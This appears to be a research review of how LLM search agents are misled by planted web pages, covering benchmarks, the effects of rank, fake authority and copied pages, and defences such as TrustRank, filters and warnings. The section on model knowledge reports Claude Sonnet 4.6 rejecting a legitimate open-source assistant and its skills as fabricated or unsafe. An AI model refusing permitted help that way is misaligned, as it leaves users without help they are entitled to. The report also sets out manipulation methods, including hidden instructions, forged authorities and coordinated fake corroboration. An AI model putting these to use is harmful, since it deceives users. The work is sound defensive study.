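ChatGPT and Meta AI look much better in the later audit, while Mistral looks the same. Euronews (2025) reports that Mistral hadn't changed between 2024 and 2025 either. However, the claims were different each time, and the questions probably were too. The 2025 rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which fits NewsGuard's usual method of testing ten claims with three kinds of prompt. One kind imitates a user who wants help spreading the claim. Neither the NPR test nor the 2026 figures in the table include such prompts, so some of the apparent improvement could come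 from easier questions.

### Why do the results differ so much?

GPT-5 answered fewer than one in five questions correctly when a false article was at the top of its search results. In a different test, chatbots using the live web debunked about three quarters of the false stories. Both results can be right because the agents were given different tasks.

| Test | Where the false content was | What else the agent could find | Newest models |
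|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Web | First result of the first search, every time | True articles on invented sites | GPT-5 |
| SealQA | Wherever the search tool ranked it | Sometimes no page with the answer | GPT-5 |
| Zhan and colleagues, false passages | 1, 3 or 5 of 10 passages | Only the other passages | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Wherever the chatbot's search found it, if it did | News reports and fact-checks on known sites | Chatbots of July 2026 |

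Placement alone could account for much of the gap. If a false page reaches the agent in a share r of searches and spoils a share h of the otherwise correct answers in those searches, it spoils r × h of otherwise correct answers overall. Shah and Ozgur set r to 1, and h was about 0.72 for GPT-5. If the same article came first in one search in ten, it would spoil about 7% of GPT-5's correct answers. NPR didn't measure how often false pages reached the chatbots. The stories had spread widely, and half of the questions assumed they were true, so r may have been fairly high.

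The supply of fact-checks differed too. In the example from the Synthetic Web, only the false article discusses the disagreement over the penalty. The true articles just state $2.5 million, so an agent that looks for an explanation of the conflict will find only the false article's. With the monastery, accurate sources discussed the disagreement, and Gemini could explain that the claim came from a Russian disinformation campaign. An LLM will also have learned in training that Russian state media have an interest in blaming Ukraine, but it can't have learned anything about a website that Shah and Ozgur invented.

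Lin and Blachez give the best evidence that a claim's topic affects how often chatbots repeat it, because they asked the same chatbots about two groups of claims in the same audit. In English, the chatbots repeated 15% of pro-China claims about the West and 33% of those about Taiwan. Few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media dominate the results. Each group had only five claims, and those about Taiwan may have been harder for some other reason. But NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that also found AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The error rate also depends on the language and on who made the chatbot. According to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026), seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims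 53% of the time.

Newer models resist false content better. When half of the passages were false, the share of wrong verdicts fell from 58.0% with GPT-4o to 39.1% with GPT-5.2, and from 36.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer Qwen and DeepSeek models also improved on their predecessors. These gains alone are much too small to explain the gap between the Synthetic Web and NPR's test. Another difference is that NPR tested finished products, whose makers choose the search engine and can add instructions or checks, while Shah and Ozgur gave each model two tools and a short prompt.

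The evidence on rank is harder to reconcile. Shah and Ozgur attribute the damage to the false article being ranked first, and Puerto and colleagues found that a page gained most from moving to the top of the model's input. Yet in SealQA's test with distractors, GPT-4.1-mini did about equally well wherever the right document was. That model was given all the documents, whereas an agent in the Synthetic Web had to choose which results to open. If an agent opens only the top result, a false page ranked first could badly mislead it, even if the model reads everything it receives with equal care.

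## What makes an agent believe one page rather than another?

Researchers can test which of two conflicting pages a model believes by asking it a question that the pages answer differently. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, did this with disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They took paragraphs from Google's results, some arguing for yes and some for no, and gave the model one of each, in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. If a paragraph was paired with six opposing paragraphs in both orders, and the model gave its answer in 9 of the 12 trials, its win rate would be 75%.

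Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs and measured the win rates again. As a control, they added only "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Edits that might impress a human reader, such as adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral, generally did no better than the control, and some did worse. But the win rate rose considerably when the paragraph began by stating which question it was about. Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely heavily on relevance and largely ignore features that people value.

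The human data in this comparison came from earlier studies, so people did not judge the same paragraphs as the models. The models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, received text without a web address, date or publisher. They were also told to use only that text, so neither a site's reputation nor the models' own knowledge could influence their answers as it normally would.

Asking a model what convinced it is a poor substitute for such experiments. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each in turn to check. The model named the right document for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among roughly nine documents per question.

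### Match with the query

Wan and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that matching the question can make a model favor a paragraph over a conflicting one, because they changed little else about the paragraph. But their edits may have worked by making the paragraph clearer as much as by making it more relevant. One successful edit added a sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious, which would help any reader who couldn't tell which answer a long paragraph supported. Similarity to the question predicted the win rate for every model except GPT-4, so the effect may be weaker in stronger models.

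Naphade's study is the closest follow-up, with 1,635 disputed questions and newer models, but it tests repetition and order and doesn't repeat the edits. Alaofi and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes rated random words as perfectly relevant if they included the query, which is consistent with Wan's finding. However, a model could rate a page as relevant and still reject its claim.

A true page can mislead an agent if it answers a slightly different question from the one asked. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted only accurate documents of this kind, and the agent adopted their answers. For example, a voter might ask what a council candidate would do about rents in new buildings, and the agent might answer with her promise to limit increases in buildings more than 20 years old. Fact-checking the page wouldn't help, because the agent's mistake is applying the promise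 to new buildings.

### Rank and timing

A high rank helps a page reach the agent, but it may matter much less after that. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with MisKnow-Agent, a system that writes false documents with chosen features. For each of 100 research tasks, they picked a false conclusion, checked by hand that it was false, and had an LLM write documents supporting it. The resulting 5,933 documents vary in how authoritative the institution behind them sounds and whether they look like a research paper, a news article, a blog or a social media post.

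Zhu and colleagues added some of these documents to the search results of two research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each agent with three LLMs. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. An average of 54.7% of reports were misled when the search results included a planted document, and none were when they did not.

The position of the planted documents in the results made almost no difference. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents were at the front, 65.5% when they were spread out, and 64.5% when they were at the back. Timing mattered far more. The rate was 40.5% when the documents arrived before the research began and 44.2% when they arrived during it, but 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research can challenge or displace a false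 document. An early document may also be overlooked among the others, in which case early true documents would be overlooked too.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, also found no significant effect of rank when they varied the position of planted pages in a list of ten results given to Gemini 3 Flash. Their search tool supplied the text of most pages along with the list, so the model didn't have to choose which to open, unlike the agents that Shah and Ozgur misled with a top-ranked article. Order can still slightly affect a model that receives all the documents. Naphade found that Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting it came first.

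### Apparent authority and style

MisKnow-Agent's documents also show how much an agent responds to an institution's name and a document's form. The table gives the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion, usually with three planted documents. The middle column averages the six combinations of agent and LLM, and the last column covers Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent.

| Planted documents | DeerFlow and WebThinker | Gemini Deep Research |
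|---|---|---|
| Paper from a high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper from a medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper from a low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

An LLM made up the institutions. In a pilot run, for example, one model generated an "Institute for Advanced Fiscal Studies" as a high authority and a "Local Household Budget Tracker" as a low one. The agents were responding to names that sounded impressive, and a search for the institution might have shown that the document was fake. Gemini's sharp drop for low-authority sources suggests that it is more sensitive to the source. However, Zhu and colleagues had to supply Gemini's documents through a feature for users' own files, which an agent may treat differently from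 web pages.

The effect of style is harder to interpret. The agents may have responded to the extra detail in research papers, which usually describe methods and results that social media posts leave out. They may also have favoured papers because the tasks called for research. Blogs did better than news articles, which would be odd if the agents were judging by a publisher's reputation. Wan and colleagues found that adding references did not make text more convincing, but they edited single paragraphs with no named source, while Zhu and colleagues used whole documents written in each style.

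The agents' LLMs could recognise the documents as misleading when asked. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools had all classified as false, and three of those models later ran the agents. As with satire, checking a page on request was easier than deciding to check it during another task.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) also tested 13 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with invented sources, and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the pages that commercial agents cited with the rest of the search results, and found that the agents tend to cite more popular sites. This doesn't show that popularity itself persuades the agents, because popular sites may also be more relevant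 or more reliable.

A source's authority may depend on how well it suits the subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested how models rate meaningless but profound-sounding statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. People tend to find such statements more credible from the scientist, but the models found them more credible from the spiritual leader. The spiritual leader lost credibility when the statements used the vocabulary of physics. A fake medical institute might therefore mislead an agent about medicines but be less convincing about jackets, although nobody has shown this for web pages.

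Chen and colleagues compared forged authority with other kinds of manipulation using their SearchGEO framework. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology that prompt the agent to recommend a product or service. Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean results and six times with planted pages, giving 264 manipulated cases per model. The planted pages replaced the first result or the first three results of a real Google search. The table shows how often the agent recommended what the planted pages promoted.

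| Kind of manipulation | Average of 13 models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that gives instructions | 0.3% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text presented as evidence | 2.4% | 0% | 18.2% |
| A snippet whose claim isn't on the page | 1.2% | 0% | 2.3% |
| One page from a fake authority | 14.2% | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Three different sources that seem to agree | 24.8% | 27.3% | 72.7% |
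| A fake authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 29.5% | 65.9% |
| All manipulated cases | 13.4% | 12.5% | 31.4% |

The overall rate at which models were misled ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini (2 of 264 cases) to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company's cheaper model was sometimes much easier to mislead than its more expensive one, as Claude Haiku was compared with Claude Sonnet. The overall rates understate the danger of the best methods, because they include three kinds, out of six, that hardly worked on most models. When the fake authority and its two supporters didn't get a recommendation, the answer still moved noticeably toward their claim in 15% of cases.

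SearchGEO can't fully separate authority from repetition, because the fake authority had one page and the most successful method had three. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the models tested, and it both wrote the planted pages and judged the answers. But Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same judgement on every answer in a sample, and pages that Claude had rewritten produced a similar pattern.

### Repetition across pages

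Whether three matching pages are better evidence than one depends on where they got their information. Suppose three newspapers report that a candidate voted against a cap on rents. The reader starts with even odds, and each newspaper is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. A report from one of them is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.8 / 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by 4. If each newspaper sent its own reporter and their errors are independent, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%. If two of them reprinted the third's story, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%.

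Even a small chance of copying matters. If c is the chance that all three reports come from one source, their agreement multiplies the odds by

(c × 0.8 + (1 − c) × 0.8³) / (c × 0.2 + (1 − c) × 0.2³)

If there is a 10% chance (c) that the matching pages all copied one source, the odds fall from 64 to 1 to about 20 to 1, and at 50% they fall to about 6 to 1. An agent that counts matching pages without considering who copied whom will be far too confident.

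*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers a useful way to test whether pages are independent, by tracing each page's claim back to where the evidence originally came from. Two newspapers with their own interviews count as two sources, but ten sites that republish one press release count as one, even if different organisations own them.

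Copying is common in ordinary news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared the text of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they checked came from news agencies or from newspapers with the same owner. About 18% of the checked matches were false alarms, mostly due to shared standard text such as login pages. Their software also missed every article that an LLM had reworded, so it can't measure how common that kind of copying is.

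### Do agents notice copying?

Metales and colleagues gave four models reports from invented outlets containing 80 false claims. The claims were about invented people so that the models could not rely on their training data to judge them. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted as true.

| Reports supplied | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
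| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three rewordings, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated reprints in different outlets as confirmation, and a note explaining the copying made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more cautious about identical text, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, even when it could answer "unsure". It had given that answer to 89% of the claims with one report.

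Gemini Pro did use the note, but it overcorrected. Three reports from one source are worth about as much as one report, and Gemini Pro had accepted 64% of the claims when it saw only one. After reading in the note that the three reports came from a single source, it accepted none. The models also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so with the note Gemini Pro would have rejected the true claims too.

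SearchGEO gives a similar result for Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating a page from the same fake institution didn't help the attack, but the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two different sources and 77% with three. So an agent can ignore obvious repetition and still fail to check whether different-looking pages have the same author. Chen and colleagues ran this test on only one model, and the repeated page was a different kind of page from the varied ones.

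Naphade found that giving a model several rewordings of one document could change more of its answers than giving it different documents. When every document opposed the model's original answer, rewordings changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.9% for different documents. But different documents were more effective when the model saw only one or two. The dataset averages fewer than five documents on each side of a question, so the different documents may have run out before the rewordings did. Repetition had less effect when the model started with one document on each side.

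Planting more documents doesn't always mislead agents more often. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of DeerFlow and WebThinker, the share of misled reports rose from 54.7% with one planted document to 61.0% with three, then fell to 58.3% with five. With Gemini Deep Research, the share doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then stayed about level.

Copies can also do harm by pushing the original source out of the results. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) had small open models search 21 million Wikipedia passages, with three passages per search and at most four searches. Adding eight reworded copies of a false claim overturned 58–73% of the answers the agents had previously got right. The share of searches that reached the original source fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight.

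Yang and colleagues examined three agents more closely. When these agents found the original, eight copies misled them on 25% to 34% of these questions, about the same as one copy. When they didn't find it, eight copies misled them on 70% to 85%. This gap may be partly because the original was easier to find for easier questions. Still, repetition seems to mislead these agents mainly by making them stop searching too soon. Eight copies of a true claim also made them stop early, but raised their accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%.

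Detecting copied claims wouldn't show an agent which claims are true. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tests rules for deciding which claims agents may store in a shared memory. A rule with perfect information about copying rejected every copied claim, whether true or false. But it stored 95% of false claims that had an independent second source, compared with 90% of true ones.

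### What the model learned in training

A model can also compare a page with what it already knows. Jiayang, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, found that models tend to rely on their own knowledge when they already have a view, and that they often pick one side of conflicting evidence without justifying the choice. Documents may sway larger models less. A curve that Naphade fitted to results from ten Llama and Qwen models implies that documents shift the probability of a "yes" by about 18 percentage points in a model with 1 billion parameters and 12 points in one with 70 billion. Size explained less than half of the variation between models.

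Knowledge from training protects a model from some false claims. When Metales and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro three copies of claims that contradicted well-known facts, it accepted only 16% of them, compared with 76% of claims about invented people. But it also accepted only 11% of genuine updates to known facts when shown three copies. This is a serious weakness in a search agent, since people often use one because the model's knowledge is out of date. A model can also trust search results too much, as DeepSeek-R1 did in SealQA when they led it to give up correct answers.

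The two most resistant models in SearchGEO made opposite mistakes on a subject they knew little about. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend "skills" (add-ons for AI assistants) for high-stakes jobs such as booking flights. Ten questions concerned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. With clean search results, GPT gave a sensible answer to all ten, while Claude gave a useful answer to none and in eight cases rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. When the results included three planted pages promoting an invented skill, Claude again refused every time, while in all ten cases GPT recommended the skill and gave the command to install it.

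GPT made the same mistake outside OpenClaw. Across three assistants, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none. The GPT models searched very little in the main test, so Chen and colleagues think they rely on what they already know. That would explain why planted pages rarely displaced familiar brands but succeeded with unfamiliar add-ons. Claude often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated.

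Claude's excessive suspicion may be narrower. Claude didn't wrongly reject anything in 11 clean tests with another assistant and ordinary developer tools. When four of the jobs were made read-only, it stopped denying that OpenClaw was legitimate, but it still gave no useful answer in three of them. An attack success rate of 0% doesn't rule out this problem, because the rate counts only the false recommendations a model accepts, not the honest ones it rejects.

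## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A misleading page can do harm only if the search engine lists it, the developer allows it, the agent believes it and, often, the user acts on it, so a defence at any of these points can stop it. Two pages described earlier show why the same defence can suit one case and fail in another. One is the clone of the shoe shop Russell & Bromley with "therussellbromleyofficial" in its address, and the other is JoeBiden.info, the 2019 parody of Joe Biden's campaign site. Nobody who wants shoes benefits from finding the clone, so a search engine can remove it without losing anything useful. Some people enjoy the parody and much of it was true, so a search engine should probably keep it, and an agent should recognise it as a parody.

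### What search companies remove

In 2026 Google widened its published definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the change, made on 15 May, adds no new rules but clarifies that the existing ones cover AI answers as well as ordinary results. Google may act against sites that break these rules, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

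The wording easily covers hidden text and link farms. It is less clear whether it covers a jacket maker that publishes a truthful list of the ten best jackets in the hope that AI Overviews will repeat it. Search Engine Roundtable warned that the usual tips for getting a brand into AI answers might now break the rules. This vagueness makes things harder for honest site owners, who can't be sure which edits are safe.

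Other companies have mostly responded to individual cases. OpenAI and Google told Germain that they were working on the weakness his hot-dog page exposed, and DuckDuckGo corrected its rabies answer and promised updates. None of these statements included a figure for how often manipulated answers still get through.

Outside tests don't settle it either. Netcraft found malicious links in 1.7% of AI answers in June 2026, and Podqi found risky sites in 4% of Gemini's answers in September. But neither compared answers before and after Google's change, and the Gemini app isn't part of Google Search. Netcraft also cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional attacks on rankings, but methods designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. Netcraft doesn't give the rate that doubled. If it was the remaining 0.22%,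 the new rate would be only 0.44%.

Spam removal usually catches clone shops late, because fraudsters can register a new address as soon as the old one disappears. It was also late for JoeBiden.info, which fell below the official site only after search companies learned that it was a parody.

### Spreading trust through links

Researchers have tried to judge sites before anyone complains about them. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started from the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones. A person vets a small number of sites, and an algorithm then spreads trust outward from them through links. The trust of a site p is

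t(p) = 0.85 × (sum of t(q) / L(q) over all sites q that link to p) + 0.15 × d(p)

where L(q) is the number of sites that q links to. The vetted sites share d equally, and it is 0 for every other site. Suppose one site with a trust of 1 links to two sites, and another with a trust of 1 links to three. An unvetted shop with links from both gets 0.85 × (1/2 + 1/3), or about 0.71.

PageRank uses almost the same formula but gives every site an equal d, which is why a link farm of 1,000 new pages can raise its target's PageRank so much. Under TrustRank, those pages have no trust to pass on unless a trusted site links to them.

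Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on about 31 million sites from AltaVista's index. To choose sites to vet, they looked for ones whose links led on to large parts of the web. Many of the top candidates were spam, because spammers had copied a whole web directory to attract links. The researchers discarded sites that no major directory listed, examined 1,250 of the rest, and accepted 178, each run by a clearly identifiable institution or company.

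They then divided all the sites into 20 groups by score and judged a sample from each. Under PageRank, almost 20% of the usable sample in the second-highest group was spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth. Under TrustRank, the top five groups contained almost no spam. One of the researchers judged the samples, which could have biased the result, but the difference is large.

TrustRank gave a score of zero to every site that had no links from other sites, honest or not. There were about 13.2 million of these, or 43% of the total. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this didn't matter much because such sites rank low anyway. It matters more when an agent searches for information about a new council candidate, whose own site may be the only good page on the subject and may have no links yet. Wu, Goel and Davison added in *Topical TrustRank* that the vetted sites may not represent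 every topic well and that the method favours larger communities. They proposed a separate trust score for each topic.

TrustRank would probably work well against the clone shop, since reputable sites have little reason to link to it. It would do badly with JoeBiden.info, because news organisations linked to the parody when they reported on it, and TrustRank counts a newspaper's link as a sign of trust even if the article calls the site a fake.

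### Scoring sites by their facts

Eleven years later, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google tried to measure accuracy directly in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They used 16 programs to extract simple claims from web pages, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". They had no known answers to check most of these claims against, so their method estimates both which claims are true and how accurate each site is. By default, it first assumes that every site is right 80% of the time. It then works out which version of each claim is most probable, uses the results to re-estimate each site's accuracy, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

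If a site's accuracy is A and a fact has n possible wrong values, the site gives the right value with probability A and any particular wrong one with probability (1 − A) / n. Suppose one site gives a candidate's year of birth as 1970 and three others give 1972. The first site's accuracy is 90%, the others' is 30%, and there are ten possible wrong years. The probability of seeing these four claims is

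- if 1970 is right: 0.9 × (0.7 / 10)³, or about 0.00031
- if 1972 is right: (0.1 / 10) × 0.3³, or 0.00027

The one accurate site narrowly outweighs the three poor ones. When the method re-estimates accuracy, this also counts against the three.

The extraction programs introduced far more errors than the pages themselves contained. The Google team therefore estimated the two kinds of error separately, so that extraction errors wouldn't make a site seem less trustworthy.

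The team used 2.8 billion extracted facts to score about 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites. They checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method can find accurate sites that few people link to, which TrustRank would tend to miss. All 15 popular gossip sites that the team looked at scored in the bottom half for accuracy, although 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank.

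The method needs a lot of simple facts from each site. The programs reliably extracted at least five from only 5.6 million of the 26 million sites, or 22%, and a local candidate's three-page site would probably not be one of them. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues noted another problem, which is that some sites copy data from others and nobody had yet managed to detect this reliably across billions of sources.

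Both example pages could therefore score well. The clone copies its product descriptions from the real shop, so most of what it says is true, except about who receives the money. JoeBiden.info was mostly accurate about Biden's record. Scoring facts helps much more against careless sites than against sites that are false only about who runs them.

Search companies keep their ranking formulas secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of either method they use today. Developers of search agents generally accept the search engine's ranking and leave any further judgement of the pages to the LLM, sometimes adding a list of sites, a warning or a filter.

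### Lists of sites and identity checks

Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers restrict their search tools to chosen sites. A list of known retailers would keep out the Russell & Bromley clone, and a list of official campaign sites would keep out the parody. BallotBot, which drew on California's official voter guide, shows how well an agent can work with a source chosen in advance.

A list of approved sites would leave out anyone not yet added, such as a shoemaker who opened last month or a candidate who entered the race yesterday. ChatGPT already leaves out many declared candidates, and a list updated monthly would make that worse. A list of blocked sites lets in every new clone until somebody reports it.

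Lists also work poorly for sites where anyone can publish. Makosiewicz's fake investigation was on Medium, and blocking Medium would also remove many honest articles. Gyöngyi and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2004, when they excluded 22 hosts of personal pages from their sample because they couldn't call any of them simply good or bad.

An identity check has the narrower aim of establishing whether a site belongs to the company or person that appears to run it. The page itself isn't enough, because a clone's operator can copy the logo and easily get the encryption certificate behind a browser's padlock, which normally shows only that its holder controls the address. Even the ownership record can mislead, as the fake "Makah Nation" entry did in the 1990s. The agent needs evidence from a source the impostor doesn't control. For the shoe shop, it could look for a link from Next, which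 acquired the brand. For Biden, it could have taken the campaign's address from his Facebook page, which ranked above the parody.

New and very small organisations may have no such outside evidence, so a strict check would reject them too. A site can also pass the check and still mislead. For example, a candidate's real site may leave out an awkward vote. Netcraft and Podqi measured how often agents linked to fake sites, but neither tested an identity check. Such a check seems the most promising defence against clones, though its benefit is still a guess.

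### Warnings and filters

SafeSearch, a test by Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, compares how well different agents handle bad pages in their search results and how much two simple defences help.

Dong and colleagues first checked how common unreliable pages are in search results. Of 8,933 top-ranked results for the kinds of queries users type, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. If such pages were spread evenly, about one search in five would have at least one among its first five results. They also asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 health questions with and without search. Its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often toward accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

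For the main test, Dong and colleagues had an LLM write 300 cases, each with a harmless question, a bad page and a checklist for judging the answer. Sixty cases covered each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, prompt injection and misinformation. The software added the bad page only to the agent's first search, after five real results. They ran each case three times, and an LLM judged the answers, agreeing with human reviewers more than 95% of the time.

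They tested 17 models, each in up to three designs. In a fixed search, the model receives the results for the user's exact question. With tool calling, the model decides when to search and what to search for. A deep research agent searches repeatedly and writes a report. For some of the models, the table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the bad page had its intended effect.

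| Model | Fixed search | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1% | 58.5% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| o4-mini | 60.2% | 43.8% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.7% | 11.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 4.6% | – |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | – |

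Changing the model made the largest difference, but the design mattered too. GPT-5 was misled less than a third as often when it controlled its own searches. The next table shows the average rates by risk. Its last column covers only five models, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

| Risk | Fixed search | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 65.3% | 45.1% | 42.2% |
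| Bias | 62.3% | 47.7% | 44.1% |
| Harmful output | 58.8% | 47.0% | 42.6% |
| Prompt injection | 55.3% | 45.5% | 10.5% |
| Misinformation | 72.9% | 61.4% | 57.1% |

Misinformation was the most successful attack in every design. An agent can learn to ignore instructions in a web page, because pages shouldn't contain instructions for it, but it can't ignore every factual claim.

The comparison between agents is more reliable than any single rate, and these rates don't estimate how often bad pages succeed on the real web. Dong and colleagues kept a case only if Qwen3-8B gave the bad answer with the planted page but not without it, so the test leaves out pages too weak to fool a small model. The models also date from 2025.

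Dong and colleagues then tried two defences on agents with a fixed search. Reminding the agent in its prompt that some websites may be unreliable made little difference. Having GPT-4.1-mini filter the results before the agent saw them cut the attack success rate roughly in half. The filter caught 44.2% of the bad pages.

GPT-4.1-mini was also the easiest model to mislead in the main test. It could recognise many bad pages when asked only to judge them, yet it repeated their claims when asked to answer a question. Zhu and colleagues found the same gap with false research documents. A separate screening step therefore helps even if the screening model is no better than the one that writes the answer.

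The filter has to process every search result a second time. With five results of up to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, that adds as many as 10,000 tokens to every search. It may also remove good pages. If it wrongly rejected 5% of them and caught real content farms as often as it caught the planted pages, it would remove 19 bad pages and 48 good ones from 1,000 results, 43 of them low-quality.

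Better-written pages would also get past the filter more often. Dong and colleagues hadn't tried to make their pages hard to detect, and most of the filter's successes came from obvious signs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* that simple filters for suspicious keywords or unnatural text gave negligible protection against more carefully made pages.

Other tests of warnings are slightly more encouraging. Chen and colleagues gave three models a longer prompt, based on advice from the security organisation OWASP, that told them to examine and compare sources and look for planted instructions. This lowered the attacks' success rate, but not to zero. They also tried the standard setup of the assistant OpenClaw, which protected two of the models but made Gemini 3 Flash easier to mislead with fake authorities. Developers therefore can't assume that a setup that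 protects one model will protect another.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies groups of LLMs that debate a question and vote. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered part of the accuracy lost to false passages. With true passages or none, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This is reasonable evidence that a mild warning does little harm to accuracy when there are no false passages, though it could still lower it by a few points.

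A warning can also name the specific mistake to avoid. *Lazy Grounding* describes a prompt that tells the agent to check whether a page meets every condition in the question. The prompt made agents less likely to take an answer from an accurate page about something slightly different, but some still did.

### Checking further, or declining to answer

The deep research results in SafeSearch suggest that an agent can protect itself by searching more. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) supports this. Agents that could keep searching were less likely to recommend fake brands than models that received a fixed set of pages, in all four combinations of model and prompt. But they weren't reliably better at explaining what was wrong with the bad pages, and their answers were somewhat less useful.

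Further searching can also cost accuracy on ordinary questions. *DRNOISE* (2026) compares two research agents on questions with and without a single misleading document.

| Agent | Correct, no misleading document | Correct, one misleading document |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| MiroFlow | 70.0% | 22.0% |

Both agents did poorly when given a misleading document, though MiroFlow did slightly better, answering about 22% of questions correctly against ReAct's 16%. Without one, MiroFlow answered 70% correctly and ReAct 81.7%. MiroFlow is therefore the better choice only if more than about 65% of questions come with a misleading document, a far higher share than most users would encounter.

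Having a second model check the first one's work may not help either. In the debate experiments, a verifier listed unsupported claims before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy, and for two models it lowered accuracy on ethics questions by 7 or 8 points. As described, the verifier had no search tool and could only read the debate. Checks probably work better when they bring in new evidence from an independent source.

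Lateral reading means checking what other sources say about a site. A search for the address "JoeBiden.info" in the summer of 2019 would have turned up news stories that called it a parody, and a search for the shoe shop's name with the word "scam" might now find Ask Silver's warning. These searches take little effort, but the agent has to think to search for the site rather than for Biden or shoes. They also fail if no one has written about the fake yet.

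When checking doesn't settle the matter, an agent can decline to answer. Wang and colleagues found that agents that weren't deceived often gave no answer because they couldn't reconcile the planted page with the real ones. That is better than repeating a falsehood, but whoever planted the page has still kept the true answer from the user. This could suit a political opponent who wanted to keep voters from learning about a candidate's rent policy.

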